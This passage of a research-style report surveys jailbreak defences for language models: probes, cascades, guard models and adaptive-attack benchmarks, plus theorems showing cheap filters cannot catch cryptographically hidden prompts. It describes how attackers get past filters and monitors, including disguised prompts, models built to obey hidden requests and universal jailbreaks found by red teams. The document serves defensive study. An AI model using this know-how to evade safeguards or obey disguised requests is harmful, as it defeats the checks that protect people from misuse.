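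Harmless queries can also be repetitive, for example when many students ask about the same exercise. The stateful defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary classifier. Better instructions for the second model might lower the stateful defence's rate, but Sabolić and colleagues did not test this.

They also did not measure how much computation and storage the system needs. Suppose each embedding contains 1,536 numbers and the system keeps a million clusters. Storing the average embedding of each cluster at two bytes per number would take about 3 gigabytes. Comparing a new query with all of them would take about 1.5 billion multiplications, fewer than a model with 7 billion weights performs for one token. The embedding model, which must process every query, and the second language model would probably need more computation than this comparison. The operator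 also has to keep the text of some queries so that the second model can read them, which takes more storage and raises privacy concerns.

### What other developers report about cost

Google DeepMind also uses probes to screen traffic to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job and cost over 10,000 times less to run. A cascade that used a probe first, then sent the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error rate than either alone. Another cascade outperformed Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was large, though, so small differences between these systems mean little.

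Experts in computer security selected and labelled many of the training examples, which included attacks spread over several turns but not the standard jailbreaks used in testing. The main probe missed only 2.4% of harmful requests altered with those jailbreaks, so what it learned about content carried over to some unfamiliar attack types. But it missed 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Flash missed 21% of these but used much more compute.

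Training can also rely on a hidden assumption about prompt length. One standard type of probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced this to about 1%, but training then took 22 times as much computation. Kramár and colleagues' new design missed 3% when trained only on short prompts. A probe that adds almost no computation per query can therefore still need heavy computation in training to work reliably on real traffic.

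OpenAI uses cascades too. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a sensitive topic, such as biology, before a model that needs more computation checks for harm. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, OpenAI also has a model called Safety Reasoner that reasons through a safety decision before giving it. Smaller classifiers select what it assesses, and it sometimes runs separately from the answer to avoid delaying the user. Running it separately doesn't reduce the computation, and the user may see harmful content before the check finishes.

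Monitoring everything with a reasoning model takes more computation. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all external use of tools by its Astra model for signs of misalignment, at a "significant compute cost". This monitoring watches for harmful behaviour by the model itself, so it is not strictly a jailbreak defence, but checking every exchange for jailbreaks in this way would require the same computation.

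AI agents make the problem harder because a single session can include many actions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe that checks tokens throughout a session. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. It also needed far less arithmetic than language-model classifiers, even assuming the classifiers could reuse 85% of their input between checks. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which specialised in cyber misuse while the classifiers were general-purpose. The probe's detection rate was still improving as the researchers added training data.

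## Whether a filter can be cheaper than the model it protects

A filter can stop most known attacks while using much less computation than the model it protects. Anthropic's latest classifiers, for example, add only about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. Guaranteeing that such a filter stops every attack is much harder. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and artificial models, so it limits what developers can guarantee but does not predict how often real filters fail.

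### What the theorem covers

The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives the formal statement. Suppose a model can spend *t* steps of computation on each token. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, the theorem covers every "efficient" filter, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε. If ε were 0.5 and the model could take a trillion steps per token, the filter's limit would be around a million steps.

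Two kinds of prompt are computationally indistinguishable if no filter within this limit can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. If D is the share of the hidden harmful prompts that the filter blocks and F is its false positive rate, then

D − F ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number that shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer. With δ = 0.1%, a filter that blocks 2% of harmless prompts would block at most 2.1% of the harmful ones. To block 90% of the harmful prompts, it would have to block at least 89.9% of the harmless ones.

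The argument has four premises:

1. The model can do a calculation that takes longer than the filter has.
2. Some prompts have a harmful meaning that only this calculation reveals.
3. Without the calculation, these prompts look like ordinary harmless ones.
4. The filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts.

The filter therefore accepts nearly all of these harmful prompts too, and the model recovers their meaning and answers them. Better training data would not help, because the filter would still have too little time to recover the meaning itself. This is consistent with erase-and-check's certificate, which applies only if the request is readable once the added tokens are removed.

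The first premise is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because developers could use it instead of the model if they trusted it, and would have to make the filter itself safe if they didn't. This argument is less convincing, because a large classifier might judge prompts well without being able to do the model's job. But running a filter as large as the model would double the computation, which few developers would want.

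The second and third premises rely on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must run one after another. In the puzzle the proof uses, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that there is no shortcut without knowing the primes. The proof also requires harmless prompts to be varied enough for hidden prompts to blend in.

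*Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture by Gluch, explains that the puzzle sets a minimum number of consecutive steps, not a minimum amount of total work. A filter cannot catch up by using more processors at once, so the unavoidable overhead is mainly delay.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety must use at least as many computational resources as capability, but their theorem does not prove this. It does not rule out a reliable filter that always takes 1% of the model's running time, because 0.01*t* eventually exceeds *t*^ε as *t* grows, for any ε below 1. A stronger assumption about the puzzle might extend the proof to such filters.

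### Whether real models and attacks look like this

The theorem shows that, for any ordinary model, someone could build a modified version that recovers and obeys hidden prompts but behaves normally on almost all others. It does not show that any model in use has this weakness. The attacker does not need to share a secret with the modified model, but somebody must have built it to behave this way. Ball and colleagues accept that the modified model's behaviour may be contrived.

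They give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. A regulator may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter would have to work on any model, including a malicious one. Weaknesses that look contrived have also led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The first reason is strong, but it matters less to a developer who trained the model and can inspect it. The Ethereum case shows that such weaknesses sometimes lead to real attacks, but it doesn't show how often they do.

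The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the proof supports. An ordinary model has this hole only if it can and will do the hidden calculation and then act on the result.

Ball and colleagues also tested two filters from 2024 on 1,097 jailbreaks, but the results are weak evidence for the theorem. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers disguised the same prompts in five ways that took extra work to read, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. However, the text given to the filters also included the original request in plain form, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain the failures.

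In a 2025 follow-up, Fairoze and colleagues got past safeguards on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with prompts that the models could decode but the filters could not, Quanta Magazine reports. This shows that attackers can exploit a filter that is less capable than the model it protects. But the prompts were not disguised with real cryptography, so a somewhat more capable filter could probably have decoded them. The theorem concerns prompts that even a more capable filter of this kind could not decode.

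### Filters that read the answer

In the proof about prompt filters, the model's final answer is ordinary harmful text, which an output filter might still catch. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for output filters. For any model, there is a modified version and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the modified model's harmful answers from harmless ones.

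"Efficient" is a much looser limit in this case. The filter can read both the prompt and the answer, and can run for longer than the model, as long as it cannot break the cryptography. It fails because the harm becomes apparent only after a calculation that is too long for it to run. The problem comes from the difference in computing power between the filter and whoever eventually uses the answer, so making the filter as powerful as the model would not solve it.

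People can use many harmful answers without a long calculation. Plain instructions for making a weapon are one example, and a filter can usually recognise them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The result could also apply to an answer that an attacker decodes later. The attacker might be willing to wait a week, but a chatbot cannot delay every answer by a week to check it.

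### Filters that rewrite the prompt

A filter might destroy a hidden meaning that it cannot read, for example by paraphrasing the prompt. Ball and colleagues call filters that can change a prompt "mitigation filters" and link them to watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, someone could build a model that gives harmful answers to prompts carrying it, and a filter limited to those edits could not remove the mark.

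This result covers filters that are more powerful than the model, but it requires that the attacker and the model share a secret key and that the watermark survive whatever the filter does. Ball and colleagues say that current techniques can't produce watermarks that resist all edits. A filter that rewrites prompts heavily could therefore still work, though it would make the answers somewhat worse.

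### Whether probes escape the theorem

The theorem applies to filters outside the model, whereas a probe reads activations that the model has already computed. If the model has to recover a hidden request before answering it, the recovered request must be represented in its activations or in the text it has generated so far. A probe could use it without repeating the recovery, so the theorem does not rule out a probe that catches these prompts with very little compute.

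There may be no filter that needs less computation than the model it protects. The model might represent the request in a form that a small classifier cannot read. If the calculation continues while the model is generating text, a probe that reads only the prompt's activations would also run before the calculation finishes.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and suggest that government auditors should have it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues similarly, but on practical grounds, that external guards miss a rich source of information inside the model. But Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, caution that the success of probes on particular systems does not guarantee that they will work in general, and that claims about unanticipated kinds of deception need further support.

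### The argument from undecidability

An older argument concerns whether a perfect filter can exist at all, whatever it costs. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that filtering text by its meaning is undecidable in general:

1. Language models can write programs.
2. A developer may want to block programs because of what they do, such as malware.
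3. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.
4. So no filter can correctly classify every program that a model might write.

Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result "does not technically apply" to real ones. They therefore offer another argument that covers answers of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any reversible way, and the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that doesn't know the encoding must allow everything or block everything.

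That conclusion follows only if the filter must treat every possible disguise as a real one. In practice, the user has to tell the model which disguise to use, and a filter that reads the whole conversation may see those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues do not prove a similar result for prompts of limited length.

In November 2026, Amer and colleagues defined the limits of the undecidability argument more precisely. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts break the rules. If no algorithm can, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

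If answers have a limited length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because a finite list could contain every forbidden answer. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^1,350 possible answers of 300 tokens, so nobody could store or search such a list directly. We can therefore infer little about how much computation a perfect filter needs from the fact that one exists. Ball and colleagues address this question.

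| Result | What it rules out | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and a model built to obey hidden prompts |
| Ball and colleagues, answers | Efficient filters, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that only a long calculation reveals |
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | Perfect filters at any cost | Computers with unlimited memory |
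| Glukhov and colleagues, disguised answers | Perfect filters that do not know the disguise | A model that can apply any reversible disguise |

The two groups' results also have different implications for how often a filter fails. Amer and colleagues stress that undecidability sets no minimum on a filter's average error. A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still almost always be right if those texts very rarely occur. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the filter misses nearly every prompt of the hidden kind, so an attacker who can produce such prompts will almost always get through.

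Amer and colleagues recommend that rules based on meaning specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the assumed attacker. They also show that rules against some actions can be enforced exactly. If an AI agent must never take any action on a list, a monitor that can see and block every action only has to check each one against the list, without predicting what a program will do.

### Whether the cryptography still holds

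Recent discoveries have made the assumption behind the time-lock puzzle less certain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that the companies still recommended moving faster to quantum-resistant encryption. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), their statement named no affected algorithm, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the puzzle in the proof. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outside researchers cannot easily check.

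Anyone who could quickly find the two primes could solve the puzzle early, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them. Other time-lock puzzles are based on lattice problems, which researchers hope will resist quantum computers. But Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds with those puzzles, because it requires puzzles that look random.

They also prove versions that don't need time-lock puzzles. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the proof needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This result covers even filters more powerful than the model, but it requires the model to cooperate with the attacker. If the time-lock assumption failed, the main theorem would no longer be proved, but filters that use less compute than the model could still be unreliable.

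### Which overhead is avoidable

None of these results sets a minimum on the computation needed to stop attacks that a filter can read quickly. Developers can therefore keep reducing the overhead of rereading prompts, testing many copies or running a large classifier on harmless traffic.

A lightweight filter outside the model cannot distinguish hidden prompts of the kind in the theorem from harmless ones. Suppose it sends a share *e* of all traffic to a second check, which catches every hidden prompt but uses as much computation as running the model. The filter sends on about the same share of hidden prompts as of harmless ones, so the system catches about a share *e* of the hidden attacks and adds about *e* times the model's computation. Catching 90% of the attacks therefore adds about 90% to the computation.

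Improving the low-compute filter does not change this trade-off as long as the filter stays outside the model and within the theorem's time limit. A probe might do better because it can use the model's own computation to send on a larger share of the hidden prompts than of the harmless ones.

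## How the families compare against attackers who adapt

Ball and colleagues' theorem limits what developers can guarantee, but only tests can show how real defences perform when attackers adapt. In published tests, adaptive attackers have beaten most families of defence, including several that had stopped nearly every static attack. An expert now needs hours instead of minutes to break the best-protected commercial systems. This improvement seems to come more from the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards than from the computation they add to each query.

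### How to run a fair adaptive test

An adaptive test looks for a defence's weakest point, so the attacker needs a real chance of finding it. The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues borrows its standards from computer security, and they amount to four requirements:

1. The attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it.
2. The attacker has a large budget.
3. People attack the system, as well as programs.
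4. Someone checks the apparent successes by hand.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences in the study, runs a model twice and compares the actions it takes. An automated attack designed without any knowledge of MELON beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. With full knowledge of the defence, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

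The limits on an attacker also affect the results. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and queries. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and which attacks looked strongest also depended on the judge. In Nasr and colleagues' main automated test, the attacker had up to 800 queries per task, but success usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

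Attacks need to be checked by hand because an automated attacker may learn to exploit the scoring program instead of the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen, so they verified their attacks manually.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

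Only two of the twelve tests involved jailbreaks. Two automated attacks on RPO, the optimised protective prompt, succeeded on 96% and 98% of harmful requests. An automated attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100%.

The other ten tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. Two of the defences tested, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, help the model distinguish the user's instructions from other text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injected instructions, but the attack success rate still rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

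Four of the ten defences were detectors, which check text separately from the model and block anything suspicious. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, adaptive attacks succeeded every time without a detector, 94% of the time against Prompt Guard 2, 90% against both Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

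The defences did better on GPT-5 Mini, another 2025 model. PIGuard reduced the success rate from 75% to 49%, although Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break these combinations too, but did not test this.

They also warn against using their results to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks, models and attacks. Circuit breakers failed more often than PIGuard, for example, but they were tested against jailbreaks, while PIGuard was tested against prompt injections. The results are strong evidence that static tests can mislead, but much weaker evidence about which family is best.

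People were the most successful attackers. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also gave to their search program. The program succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the best individual in 75%. All of the scenarios involved prompt injection. The participants did not know whether a defence was in place, so they had less information than they would have in a fair test.

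A defence can make each attempt much less likely to succeed and still fail this kind of test. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 9 attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. The rates are noisy because participants varied in skill. In another scenario, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 than without it.

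### Guardrails on the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they tested all their guardrails on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), with the same judge. They used nine attacks. Six were static, meaning every guardrail faced identical prompts. The other three, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, adjusted their prompts during the attack, but the researchers did not redesign them for particular guardrails.

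The table shows attack success rates for some of the guardrails, with an average for the six static attacks. The guard models WildGuard and GuardReasoner can check prompts or answers, and their figures are for checking prompts. Delay and memory are scaled from 0 for the guardrail that added the least to 1 for the one that added the most.

| Guardrail | Static attacks | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming | Delay | Memory |
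|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13% | 49% | 91% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 9.5% | 14% | 48% | 96% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.7% | 14% | 50% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| GradSafe | 9.2% | 7% | 45% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.3% | 7% | 36% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Guard | 6.5% | 17% | 0% | 91% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 5.0% | 3% | 0% | 96% | 0.12 | 0.59 |
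| GuardReasoner | 4.2% | 3% | 1% | 92% | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Attacks succeeded least often against GuardReasoner, averaging 13.5% across all nine attacks, compared with 23.7% without a guardrail. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before deciding, which helps explain why it was among the slowest guardrails. It also used the most memory and, judging by its published score, blocked roughly 10% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Attacks succeeded almost as rarely against WildGuard, at 14.3%, and it added much less delay.

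SmoothLLM had the highest average attack success rate, at 30.3%, which is worse than with no guardrail. Nearly all of the increase came from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Excluding that attack, the average is 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no guardrail. Every conversation that got past SmoothLLM in that test counted as a successful jailbreak, which did not happen with most of the other attacks. This may reflect a problem with how the test applied SmoothLLM to conversations. It is safer to conclude that SmoothLLM gave little protection overall, which Pratap and colleagues also found on newer models in 2026.

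An average can hide large differences in how well a defence blocks each type of attack. Prompt Guard, the 2024 predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, blocked every handwritten jailbreak and every LLM-Fuzzer prompt, but let through 94% of TAP prompts and all of the harmful requests in Bengali. It still came first in Wang and colleagues' overall ranking, because three of the ranking's five scores measure delay, memory and false positives.

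X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrail versions in the full benchmark, about as often as with no guardrail. It succeeded at least 95% of the time even against the versions that read both the prompt and the answer. Gradient Cuff did best, with an attack success rate of 64%, but the rate was 93% on Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model with weaker safety training.

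GuardReasoner and WildGuard stopped nearly all LLM-Fuzzer attacks, even though LLM-Fuzzer adapts to replies. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another.

### The families side by side

The next table compares one example from each family. A dagger marks a result that cannot be compared with the others because the models, requests, judges or measures differ. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues' benchmark and are comparable within each column. Without a guardrail, static attacks in that benchmark succeeded 10.0% of the time, and X-Teaming, the adaptive attack used here, succeeded 91% of the time.

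| Family and example | What it assumes | Where the cost falls | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Attack text is improbable | Every query, very little | 9.5% succeed | 96% succeed |
| Altered copies: SmoothLLM | Small changes to the text break the attack | Every query, one answer per copy | 20.7% succeed | 85% succeed |
| Gradients: Gradient Cuff | The model still refuses some of the time | Every query, up to 110 sampled answers | 4.3% succeed | 64% succeed |
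| Activations: MTK | Jailbreaks look unusual inside the model | Every query, very little | 95% of GCG prompts detected† | 76% of adapted GCG prompts detected† |
| Guard model: GuardReasoner | Harmful prompts resemble its training examples | Every query, a second model that reasons in writing | 4.2% succeed | 92% succeed |
| Adversarial training: CAT | Resistance to altered embeddings carries over to text | Once, in training | GCG falls from 39% to 4%† | 88% for a new attack not tailored to CAT† |
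| Protective prompt: RPO | Attacks used in the search represent later ones | Once, plus 20 tokens per query | PAIR falls from 50% to 6%† | 96% to 98% succeed† |
| Unlearning: circuit breakers | Training examples cover the harmful content | Once, in training | GCG falls from 73% to 3%† | 100% succeed† |
| Content classifiers: Constitutional Classifiers | Written rules cover the harmful content | Training, plus about 1% per query in the newest version | Success falls from 86% to 4.4% in the 2025 version† | Hours of red-teaming, not a success rate† |

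"Static" is a slight simplification for adversarial training and unlearning. Researchers ran GCG separately on each trained model, so the prompts were new, but they did not adapt the method to the defence.

The daggers cover every family that changes the model's weights, so the evidence does not show whether training generally withstands adaptive attackers better than guardrails do. Answering that would require one group to attack all the defences on the same model, with the same requests and budget. Safe Unlearning also has no result here against an attack designed to beat it. The 100% for circuit breakers raises doubts about related methods, but the forgetting terms differ enough that the result may not carry over.

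The content classifiers are the hardest to compare with the other families because their developers asked people to find a universal jailbreak, whereas most academic tests count any harmful answer as a success. However, people competing for large rewards have also spent thousands of hours attacking these classifiers, which is a much harder test than most other defences in the table have had.

### Whether more computation buys robustness

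In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, guardrails that added more delay did not reliably protect better against X-Teaming. The three slowest were Gradient Cuff and the two versions of GuardReasoner. X-Teaming succeeded about as often against either version of GuardReasoner as it did with no guardrail, and Gradient Cuff lost most of its advantage on Vicuna.

Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks beat MELON 89% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though MELON roughly doubles the computation by running the model twice. They report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. By contrast, the newest Constitutional Classifiers need less than a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version, with no clear loss of robustness.

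How a defence uses computation probably matters more than how much it uses. More computation can help when it gives the defence new information. Classifiers that read the prompt and answer together outperformed a pair that read them separately, and training on more varied prompts made DAT more resistant to an unfamiliar attack. Repeating a check that an attack can already pass helps much less. For example, extra copies of the prompt in SmoothLLM cannot help if the attack works on most of them.

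This evidence is indirect, because none of these tests varied only the amount of computation while the attacker adapted. A much larger GuardReasoner, trained on long conversations, might stop X-Teaming. But the existing results give developers little reason to expect a slower defence to be stronger.

A more capable model does not reliably help either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. This gap between model and monitor is a practical version of the one in Ball and colleagues'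 theorem.

### What an attack costs

The UK AI Security Institute measures an attacker's effort, which a 100% success rate does not show, as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested, but the time varies greatly. For two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, it rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. A publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak the first system, but the second required a new attack.

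The institute credits such progress to added layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The comparison covers only two systems, so it cannot show how much each layer contributed.

Protection is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, put the time to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its guardrails, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

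The figures for 2026 are similar. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that the red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In July, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in GPT-5.6, according to *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026). It often developed them within hours, but OpenAI had given it access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

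Other testers measure the attacker's cost in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

A model that withstood this test may still have a universal jailbreak. The UK institute had broken GPT-5.6 earlier the same month. Kahn also reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within days of its release in June, which led the US government to impose export controls on the model. The companies may have fixed those weaknesses before FAR.AI's test, or the test may have given attackers less access or time.

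Newer models still sometimes fail on a single attempt. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a jailbreak for chemical weapons at 5.7% per attempt for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 95% against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and one success is not a universal jailbreak. However, the attacks came from earlier public competitions, so someone who adapted them to these models might do better.

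### The attacker's cost against the defender's

An attacker may pay once for a jailbreak and use it many times, while the operator pays to check every query. Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and needs 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak, for a total of $1,400. If the operator handles 10 million queries a day and spends $0.001 checking each one, it spends $10,000 a day, about seven times the attacker's one-time cost.

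That comparison makes the defence look worse than it is, because the same $10,000 also stops everyone who is unwilling or unable to spend $1,400. It may also force a determined attacker to pay repeatedly, if the operator finds and blocks each jailbreak. Let *H* be the number of hours the attacker needs to find a jailbreak, and *R* the number of hours the operator needs to discover and block it. An attacker who starts again each time has a working jailbreak for a share

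*R* / (*R* + *H*)

of the time. The table gives this share for two values of each.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Blocked after 24 hours | Blocked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 13% |

Increasing the time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 7 hours achieves fairly little if each jailbreak then works for a day, but it makes a large difference if defenders respond quickly. This is a reason to devote some defence resources to detecting and repairing successful attacks, which tests of individual defences do not measure.

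The calculation assumes that each new jailbreak takes as long to find as the last. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Kahn that fixing the jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6 blocks those specific attacks but not the whole category. If a small variation still works, the second search could be much shorter than the first.

Automation may also reduce the expert time needed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Sabolić and colleagues tested against stateful classifiers. The institute reported that the attack produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

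### Whether unlimited budgets overstate the risk

Defenders can reply that a test with an almost unlimited budget exaggerates the practical risk. Few attackers have hundreds of contestants working for them, detailed knowledge of the safeguards or privileged access. The hackers in Cisco Talos' logs mostly just claimed to have permission. A defence that stops attackers like these is useful even if experts can beat it.

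Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a wider defence. But they set out to learn whether defences work, not how hard they are to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is very different from cryptography, which would take more computation than anyone has to break. A developer who claims that a defence is robust should therefore expect others to test it with extensive resources. If the developer claims only that the defence makes attacks harder, the test should measure how much harder.

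The UK AI Security Institute gives a broader reason to make attacks harder. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly. But strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this delay, or "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers can easily find them.

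This argument is convincing for harms that people can prepare for. It is weaker where one success could be catastrophic, because a well-funded group can pay for seven hours of expert work, or even seven hundred. The effort required can also fall sharply once someone shares a jailbreak. The institute's 10-minute result used a weakness that was already public, so the first attacker's effort may be a poor guide to how much later attackers need.

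The harm also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles the severity scores that security teams already use for software flaws. Under such a scheme, a jailbreak that takes an expert a week and yields one minor answer would rank far below one that anyone can copy to get help with a cyberattack, although most of the tests above would count both as successes.
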